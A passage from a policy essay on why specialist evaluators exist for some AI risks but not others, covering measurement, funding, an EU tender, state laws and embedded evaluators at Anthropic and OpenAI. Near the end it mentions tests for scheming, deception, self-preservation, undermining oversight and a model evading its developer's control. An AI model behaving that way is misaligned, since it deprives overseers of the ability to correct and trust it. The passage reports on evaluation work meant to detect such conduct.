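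Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that nobody can infer safety from a model's performance alone, however good the test. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.) They draw on the study of industrial accidents, which often happen even when every component works as designed. Boeing, for example, persuaded regulators to accept a new subsystem in its 737 MAX by pointing to the subsystem's success in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, Boeing didn't tell the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

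Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by a test of one part. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about alignment.

These arguments apply to every risk area, so they can't explain on their own why cyber attack has a specialist evaluator and manipulation doesn't. A cyber score doesn't show how much damage attackers will do, because that depends partly on how fast defenders repair their systems. But cyber tests measure something much closer to the harm than manipulation tests do. A model that breaks into a real system during a test has done what defenders want to prevent, while a changed answer on a questionnaire is only a sign that something harmful might follow.

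Kroll and colleagues also see some hope for measurement. They suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering called STAMP, in which analysts define the losses they want to avoid, map who or what controls each part of a system, and look for paths that lead to those losses. They leave open how well this would work for AI. An independent organisation could specialise in such analysis, though it would need to examine a company's staff and procedures as well as its models.

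### How informative a test has to be

EU law makes the quality of a test a legal question, because the principle of proportionality lets a regulator impose a burden only if it serves its purpose, no lighter burden would work equally well, and its harm doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to AI model testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Many of them work for the EU AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, but the Commission stresses in *New paper in Science* (2026) that they wrote in a personal capacity.

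Their first requirement is that a test be suitable, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk. They suggest four criteria:

- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, including incomplete information and human behaviour.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- Specific: it bears on a particular path from the model to harm.
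- Rigorous: it follows the standards of measurement science.

A suitable test must also be necessary, meaning no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the company's business. The regulator then weighs the information the test would provide against its burden.

The paper's only case study covers the use of AI to find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval points the model to the relevant code, which makes the test cheap to run but unrealistic. A model that fails even this test is probably not dangerous in this respect, but passing is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of security professionals and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym is highly realistic and covers the most flaws, but appears to cost the most to run. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval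 and require the others only if it saw signs of higher risk.

A similar sequence of tests would be hard to build for manipulation. A cheap screening test is useful only if some models fail it, and leading models already write fluent, persuasive prose, so a regulator would probably have to go straight to experiments on people. For concentration of power, it isn't clear what the most informative test would be, let alone the cheapest adequate one.

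An EU regulator can't require a test that isn't informative enough to be suitable, so weak measurement could also deprive evaluators of clients. However, Mougan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to weigh the information a test provides against the burden it imposes. They also point to the EU's precautionary principle, which favours further testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk. Under that principle, a weak result would be a reason to look for a better test.

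### How measurement improved in biology

The main reply to this view is that measurement improves after people invest in it. In biology, most public studies of uplift tested whether AI helped people plan a procedure or find information. The few studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had no more than ten participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from three companies. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks representing the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged each task against a fixed criterion without knowing which group the participant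 was in.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet but no AI. The AI group did better on some intermediate measures. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

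This result is weak too, because only nine people finished the core tasks and the trial couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. More participants would fix that problem, and the result was still useful. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, the result surprised most of them, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

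In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later reanalysed the trial's data on a task in which participants chose pieces of DNA and joined them. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them lacked manual skill. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain many of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. With the new analysis, the trial is more informative about the 2025 models but less reassuring about current ones.

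*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that on computer-based tasks, by contrast, novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. Only 57 novices took part, 10 of them without a scientific background, and none had to handle cells or equipment. Together, this study and the laboratory trial suggest that AI improved people's performance on questions and code well before it clearly improved their success in the laboratory.

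Progress in testing for biological risks took people and time as well as money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it was running. SecureBio tripled the headcount of its AI team in 2025. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that it spent much of the year building tests of whether models expand harmful capabilities, beyond whether they know biology. If nobody makes a similar effort on manipulation, poor tests there are weak evidence that good tests are impossible. OpenAI's measurability criterion can then keep an area off its list because nobody has built the tests.

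### Harms with no agreed outcome

People agreed on how to measure success in the biology trial, which funding can't guarantee in every risk area. To pass the cell-growing task, a participant had to transfer the cells to fresh dishes three times in a row and keep more than 85% of them alive. Virologists, companies and governments could accept that count even if they disagreed about the danger.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want uplift studies to become standard practice in AI safety. Such a study needs a harmful task at which a person clearly succeeds or fails. Concentration of power has no obvious task of this kind. A government that uses AI to replace half its civil service might be cutting waste or removing the people who could refuse an illegal order, and observers would disagree about which, partly along political lines. Emotional reliance on a chatbot is similarly hard to measure,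 because hours of use could indicate harm to one person and comfort to another. Adding participants would make the estimate of hours more precise but wouldn't show whether those hours were harmful.

The difficulty of measuring harm doesn't explain all the thin areas. Everyone agrees that a nuclear explosion is a harm, and the obstacles to evaluating that risk are secrecy and danger. Some multi-agent failures also have clear outcomes, such as a market crash or an agreement to fix prices. Even where people disagree about the outcome, an evaluator could report several measures and let readers decide which matter. Kroll and colleagues describe how the lawyer Ralph Nader persuaded Americans in the 1960s that some injuries manufacturers had dismissed were car-safety problems. Public argument changed the definition of harm, and engineers could then design cars with the new definition in mind.

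If difficulty of measurement is the main obstacle, tests in these areas should produce results too weak to act on. An estimate ranging from no effect to a large one would fit this prediction, but it would fit a lack of funding equally well, because a bigger study would narrow the range. Better evidence would be large, well-funded studies whose results reverse after small changes to the set-up, or that precisely measure something nobody can connect to harm. A developer changing a safeguard because of a manipulation test would be evidence against the view.

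## The view that funders are missing

Testing for biological risk improved after somebody paid for a large laboratory trial. On the view that funders are missing, similar funding would bring similar progress on manipulation or multi-agent risk. Researchers in those areas already have methods worth using, but no one pays a permanent team to use them.

### Testing as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and if nobody can withhold it from people who haven't paid. A published finding that a model manipulates its users is a public good. Regulators, schools, rival developers and the users themselves can all act on it without paying the evaluator. Each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, so the work may never happen unless a donor or a government funds it.

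*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes this argument formally for benchmarks. Let I be the money spent on keeping a benchmark valid, B the validity it buys, V(B) the value of that validity to society, and C(I) the cost. A planner acting for everyone would choose I to maximise V(B) − C(I). A private producer keeps only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises αV(B) − C(I). It therefore stops spending while another dollar would still bring society more than a dollar's benefit.

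The shortfall can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit in millions of dollars is 20 times the square root of the millions spent. Society would do best to spend $100 million, but a producer that kept 30% of the benefit would spend only $9 million.

The cost also recurs. A test question distinguishes between models only if it is about as hard as the best models can manage, so each new generation of models makes some questions too easy. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models beat the human score within eighteen months. A single grant can therefore pay for a good test that is useless two years later. Replacing the outdated questions takes experts who are rare and expensive. On micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for such work, people earn more per hour than in their main jobs, and that premium is about 28 percentage points higher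 for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

As it stands, the argument applies to every risk area, including those that already have a specialist evaluator. Testing is also partly a private good. A developer can buy a confidential test of its own model, much as it buys a security audit, and an evaluator can refuse to run it unless paid. Esposito and Zhang themselves recommend keeping live test questions secret, which would make it easier to charge for a benchmark.

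The argument can explain why these areas lack specialist evaluators only if α is lower there, meaning that whoever pays for a test keeps less of the benefit. That seems likely. If a model helps hackers, they may attack the developer's own systems or its business customers. But if a model helps a government escape the control of its courts, most of the loss falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

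The history of industrial inspection fits this reading. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV, which now inspects cars and medical devices. The entrepreneurs had reason to pay for inspections themselves, without a charity's help, because an explosion would have wrecked their own premises.

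### What grant-makers pay for

Grants to third parties are one of four ways to get an evaluation built, according to *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. A government can also build it, work with a contractor, or leave the job to the developer.

The best evidence that grants work comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its 2023 call for benchmarks helped fund LAB-Bench, which covers biological research, and Cybench, which covers cyber security. The British and American government institutes, which have permanent staff, later used both benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

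In a 2025 call on capability evaluations, Coefficient Giving asked for tests of four abilities:

- automating AI research;
- mastering unfamiliar, competitive environments;
- undermining human oversight;
- carrying out cyber attacks.

Persuasion appeared only as one example of a skill that could undermine oversight. Applicants could propose testing another ability if they had a specific threat model showing that it was necessary for a global catastrophe. They also had to test AI agents. A group that wanted to measure how chatbots affect teenagers would have had little reason to apply. UK AISI set a similar limit in its call for outside evaluations, which was subtitled "Extreme Risks from Frontier AI".

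Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was broader, covering model evaluations as well as law and policy, but it too excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risk. An applicant could probably have shown that relevance for work on an AI-assisted seizure of power, but less easily for work on damage to schools or public debate.

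Other recent programmes differ more in subject. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call on AI and global health. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites work on what countries other than the United States and China can do. Yang (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that SFC, a non-profit, is offering a prize for safety checks in which one developer helps an independent auditor inspect another. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) is from a developer, Thinking Machines Lab.

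| Funder and programme | Money | Subject | Use to a thin area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant | Catastrophic risk | Possible for power concentration |
| Coefficient Giving, global health | $10–30 million in total | AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries | Research and policy on harm to society, not model testing |
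| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million in total; most grants $100,000 to $2 million | Middle powers, including their role as outside evaluators | Possible, if an applicant chose one |
| SFC prize | $5–20 million in total | Leaks from laboratories and escapes from test environments | Little |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant | Safety of models whose weights anyone can download | Possible for a small study |

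None of the five focuses on testing models in a thin area. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a dedicated funder of multi-agent research, and its awards include $150,974 to a single researcher. In 2024 Anthropic invited proposals for outside evaluations that covered two other thin areas, among other things: nuclear misuse, as part of CBRN risks, and "social manipulation", according to *Anthropic's New Initiative for Developing AI Model Evaluations*. Neither area has gained a specialist since, though Anthropic was asking for new tests and did not promise anyone a permanent team.

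### Grants for projects and money for teams

A grant for a paper ends when the paper is finished, but a specialist evaluator has to pay salaries between projects so that its staff are available when a developer offers two weeks of access to a new model.

Redwood Research already had grant funding when OpenAI needed outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, also depends on gifts, and its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that it has never done a paid evaluation. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations. These cases show that an evaluator can keep a team without a paying client. Transluce's funding also shows why outsiders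 question the independence of the results, since more than a third of its income came from people whose wealth may rise with the value of the companies it tests.

A newcomer in an area with few or no evaluators would struggle to get such support. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving usually limited first grants to one or two years and set a higher bar for general support than for projects. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, but would consider one with a single well-defined task. It also looked for a record of successful work. This caution is sensible with someone else's money, but an area that has never had an evaluator is unlikely to contain a group with relevant experience.

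Grant funding can also disappear. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for work on AI and forecasting. Eighteen days later, it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned, according to an update to its *Request for Proposals*. An evaluator can't build a permanent testing team on such unreliable income. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for assessors "unpredictable and insufficient".

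### Proposals to pool the money

Koivula and Tlaie would replace much of this giving with an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate each contribution at $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays its auditors. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, which mixes company and philanthropic money. An independent non-profit would run the new fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that no developer could reward an assessor for leniency.

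The fund would have enough money to cover the five thin areas. One study a year in each, at the $1.9 million cost of the biology trial, would total $9.5 million, less than the smallest of these contributions. But the fund would accept only assessors who have a record in red teaming and use methods from an approved list. An area with no approved method would have no eligible assessor, so most of the money would probably go to biology, cyber attack and the other areas that already have specialists.

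The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Developers would choose whether to pay the fee. If the public-good argument is right, this will cause trouble, because a company that doesn't pay still benefits from the methods and standards that others have paid for. The proposal also includes money for new auditors, which could help a risk area with few or no specialist evaluators if the clearinghouse decided to accredit anyone in it.

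Kalkar and colleagues avoid the problem of voluntary payment by making the fee compulsory. They draw on the American drug industry, whose fees have helped to pay for the government's review of new medicines since 1992. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and hire evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in running it. It would divide its budget among five accounts:

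- verification work;
- a reserve for repeat tests and incidents;
- grants for shared methods and new entrants;
- public reporting;
- administration.

The third account would matter most to the thin areas, because it could pay someone to develop a test before any qualified evaluator existed. Kalkar and colleagues don't specify how the money would be divided among the accounts, so the size of this one is unknown. Lawmakers would decide which risks require verification, and evaluators could not add any. Most current bills concentrate on catastrophic risk, so spending from the verification account could easily do the same.

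Anthropic (2026) also supports government or pooled funding in its *Advanced AI Framework*, along with help for organisations that want to become evaluators. The framework's proposed duties cover biological weapons, cyber attack, loss of control and automated AI research, though Anthropic expects the list to change. The existing specialists work on these risks or closely related ones. A fund tied to this list could give them much more money and leave the five thin areas as they are.

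A state could fund a permanent laboratory instead of paying private evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one that would develop test methods and benchmarks under a long-term partnership with the US Department of Commerce. The laboratory's work would have to match government priorities, which might suit research on nuclear misuse but would be awkward for studying how a government could use AI to escape the control of courts and voters.

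### Narrow priorities or too few applicants

As noted earlier, evaluation funding is more concentrated than chance would produce, which fits the idea that a few donors' tastes decide which areas get an evaluator. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum share board members and grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared backgrounds could lead many organisations to overlook the same risks, even if their individual tests are sound.

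A large increase in philanthropic money is about to test this. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If the thin areas lack evaluators because of a general shortage of money, they should begin to gain them as these gifts arrive.

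The new donors may not fund these areas, because they resemble the old ones. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours causes such as AI safety and global health. The money could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading developers lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that even donors outside those companies have much of their wealth tied to AI.

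The opposing explanation is that funders would pay for this work if anyone good applied. This has some support. The NTIA, a US government agency, summarised public comments in *fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) and listed a shortage of people able to evaluate AI, particularly where the questions are social as well as technical. It also listed inadequate funding. The areas that lack specialist evaluators need this mix of expertise most, since a manipulation study, for example, takes psychologists as well as engineers.

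There is little evidence from funders themselves, and none appears to have announced that a call on manipulation, power or multi-agent risk drew few or weak proposals. The closest evidence is that Coefficient Giving decided in 2026 to move staff from its open governance call to finding critical gaps itself. This could mean that it wasn't receiving good proposals for those gaps. But it also said it was excited about the applications it had funded, and it had told applicants in advance which subjects to leave out.

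The two explanations also reinforce each other. Researchers don't train for jobs that no one funds, and funders then find nobody with experience to hire. FAR.AI and Apart Research, both competent groups from neighbouring fields, moved into manipulation testing once there was money for a defined task, which suggests that the cycle can be broken. But two groups are a small sample, and manipulation testing may be easier to enter than nuclear testing, which requires a security clearance that money can't buy.

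If a lack of funders is the main obstacle, areas without a specialist evaluator should have published methods good enough to inform a decision, but no organisation running them on new models. A donor could test this view directly by giving a capable group in one of these areas five years of general support. If the group produced sound results and no developer or regulator wanted them, the main obstacle would be a lack of clients.

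## The view that no client pays for the tests

A donor could pay a manipulation-testing team's salaries for five years but couldn't give it access to an unreleased model. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can provide that access, delay a release or add a safeguard. On this view, these risk areas lack specialist evaluators because no developer or government has asked for the tests.

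A client in this sense doesn't have to pay. METR takes no money from OpenAI or Anthropic for its assessments, but both are its clients because they invite the work, give METR access to their systems and have decisions to make that depend on the results. A donor's money alone would not provide that access or a use for the results.

Repeat business also helps a competent group become a specialist, because the prospect of testing another model gives the team a reason to stay together.

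If this view is right, evaluators will appear in a neglected area once someone pays for tests, moving from neighbouring fields if necessary. An adequately paid contract that attracted no competent bidder would count against it, as would a group that completed such a contract and then disbanded even though the client wanted more work.

### What developers and governments buy

Developers pay for tests that provide evidence for their safety frameworks. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, undermining oversight, planning laboratory work and offensive cyber security. It did not list persuasion, which it had removed from its framework earlier that year. Anthropic's outside testing looks similar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), UK AISI received an early version of an Anthropic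 model in September 2025 and tested it for signs of misalignment, such as self-preservation and awareness of being evaluated. Apollo Research also tested a version before release.

Governments buy much the same tests. UK AISI set up a fund for outside tests of dangerous capabilities, worth £2.3 million for the five months to March 2025 according to Contracts Finder (2025), a British government procurement site. A later contract covering cyber attack and autonomous action drew 18 bids, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The competition ran through a government purchasing system for AI suppliers, so some bidders were probably general software firms, but 18 is still a lot for a field with so few specialists.

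The timing doesn't always support this view. Donors paid for LAB-Bench and Cybench before the government institutes used them. METR's report on GPT-4 dates from March 2023, before any leading developer had published a safety framework. But OpenAI was already willing to let outsiders test its model, which suggests that a client's interest can be enough without a formal requirement.

All these purchases were in areas that now have specialists, so they can't show what would happen if someone bought tests in an area that has none.

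### The European Commission's tender

The European Commission has come closest to running that experiment. Its AI Office can monitor developers' compliance with the EU AI Act, evaluate their models and restrict a model's availability. In 2025 it sought contractors to help, under the title "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9,080,000 and listed six lots:

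1. CBRN
2. Cyber offence
3. Loss of control
4. Harmful manipulation
5. Sociotechnical risks
6. Software and infrastructure for testing AI agents

Two of these lots, manipulation and sociotechnical risks, are in areas with no specialist evaluator. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post urging safety groups to bid, lists the first four lots at €1.8 million, €2 million, €1.8 million and €1.2 million. The €1.2 million lot, for manipulation, was the smallest of the four. That leaves about €2.3 million for the last two lots.

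The European Commission's tender notice, republished on a Lithuanian site as *Belgija*, describes similar work for each of the five risk lots. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to model the risk, write scenarios and set thresholds. It then builds new tests, fits existing public tests into the same scheme and writes a standard procedure for reporting the results. The Commission can also order red teaming or uplift studies when needed, and receives regular briefings on new models and incidents.

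FAR.AI, a non-profit known for general AI safety research, leads the CBRN lot for three years. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat models, Equistamp for engineering and Nemesys Insights for expertise in all four kinds of CBRN threat. The Commission has therefore bought some private expertise on nuclear and radiological misuse, though only as one part of one lot. This was SecureBio's second major government contract for biological tests, after one from CAISI in the United States (SecureBio, 2026).

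The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the EU Code of Practice. It works with the research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

FAR.AI is a subcontractor responsible for red teaming in the manipulation lot. It did not name the lead contractor when it announced its role, and there is little public information about this lot.

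The tender supports the view's main prediction. The Commission offered money for work on two neglected areas, and capable organisations took it. None of them was previously known as a specialist evaluator in either area. Three years is also long enough to build a team.

The sums are small, however. Spread evenly over three years, the CBRN budget comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations, or about one salary each. The biology trial described earlier cost $1.9 million, so a single study of that size would use up most of the three-year budget. Founders Pledge's funding of the manipulation tests suggests that the Commission's fee was also too small to cover their full cost, since a donor would otherwise have had less reason to contribute. In manipulation, at least, the views that clients are missing and that funders are missing may both be partly right.

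The Commission will also keep the new tests private. This keeps the questions out of developers' training data, but a contractor could do excellent work on manipulation that other scientists can't check and other clients never hear about. The AI Office could use the results to restrict a model, which would easily meet the condition that a specialist's tests inform decisions. The teams' survival past 2028 will depend on whether the Commission buys more tests.

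### What the Code of Practice asks developers to buy

EU rules also give developers a reason to hire evaluators. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to a model or order its recall took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

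The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole, but the Code doesn't single any of those out for compulsory testing. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model for the risks it assesses. The evaluators need adequate access, information and time, as Brundage's institute AVERI has stressed, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). So, on paper, evaluators of harmful manipulation have had clients since the first companies signed.

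There are two exceptions. One covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The other excuses a signatory that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. That signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

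The second exception is reasonable for any single developer, since nobody can hire an evaluator who doesn't exist. But it also keeps areas without evaluators from gaining any, because developers who find nobody carry on, and no money reaches the people who might have become qualified. The Code expects an evaluator to have both expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and very few psychologists who study manipulation have both. A company that would prefer no outside scrutiny also has little reason to search hard.

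The requirement to allow for uncertainty could break the trap if the AI Office enforced it strictly. A developer that had to delay a model because it lacked an outside test might find it cheaper to train an evaluator. The tender could also remove the excuse that evaluators are unqualified, since developers will find it difficult to say that of FAR.AI's manipulation team after it has spent three years attacking models for the Commission.

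### What American states require

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, will require developers to buy these audits from January 2028, but it does not require them to buy model tests. The duty applies to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

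The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. An accountancy firm could do much of this work without testing a model, by comparing what the company promised with what its records show. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it could presumably answer that none did.

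The audit follows the framework, and the framework has to cover only catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has the most precise definition. It counts a foreseeable and material risk that a leading model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
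- carried out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Illinois's definition is similar. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, summarises it as mass casualties or property damage caused by help with weapons, autonomous attacks or escape from the developer's control.

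Nuclear misuse therefore falls within these laws, but manipulation qualifies only in marginal cases. California's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences, so a model that swindled people out of $1 billion on its own initiative might count, but a political party's use of the same model to deceive voters would not. A slow rise in emotional dependence and a bloodless seizure of power would fall outside the definition, for much the same reasons that they fit badly with OpenAI's criteria.

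The penalties are also modest. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Concern for their reputation will probably do more than the fine to make them take the audit seriously.

Other states have proposed creating evaluators without requiring developers to use them. California's SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent verification organisations, and Connecticut has opted for a pilot. Designated organisations might still attract clients if insurers or large purchasers began to ask for their certificates. Otherwise, an organisation designated to assess manipulation would have no clients.

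MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise for the Illinois audits. This is a second natural test of the prediction. If the view is right, several competent auditors should be in business by 2028, all checking frameworks for weapons, cyber attack and loss of control.

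### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have recently begun to buy far more than the law requires. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

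Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. The combined sum is close to 200 times the value of the entire EU tender. As the view predicts, a large firm that few people would have called an AI evaluator is setting up a practice because a client wanted one.

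The money is going to familiar subjects. Accenture will red-team the models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October to assess risks, and SecureBio is also working with the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

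OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains models and uses them internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims:

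1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring such behaviour out.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These questions are important, and only someone inside the company could answer the first or the third. But answering them would deepen the study of autonomy and deception, which already have specialist evaluators. The table compares the new sources of demand with the areas that have few or no specialists.

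| Thin area | EU tender | EU Code of Practice | State definitions of catastrophic risk | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Own lot, €1.2 million | Named risk | Marginal: theft by deception, by a model acting alone | None announced |
| Nuclear and radiological misuse | Part of the CBRN lot | Named risk, as part of CBRN | Covered | None announced |
| Many agents together | No lot | Not named | Only if one incident fits the definition | None announced |
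| Concentration of power | No lot | Not named | Not covered | None announced |
| Harm to society at large | Sociotechnical lot | General duty to consider | Mostly not covered | None announced |

Among these risk areas, manipulation has the most demand for testing in Europe but almost none in America. Almost no client anywhere pays for tests of multi-agent risk or power concentration, although contractors on the sociotechnical lot could test parts of either.

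Publication has caused the most friction. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without a company veto. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. These reports can both be true because Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions but can require it to remove some of the details a reader would need to judge them.

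Apollo's terms at OpenAI are more explicit. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a serious restriction, because talking to staff is one of the main benefits of working inside the company. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to attest, so readers would know something was missing.

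Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, since OpenAI offers access to only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. That seems fair, because an evaluator who sees only what the client selects for each question can't easily tell when the client has overlooked a question.

### Evaluators who depend on the client

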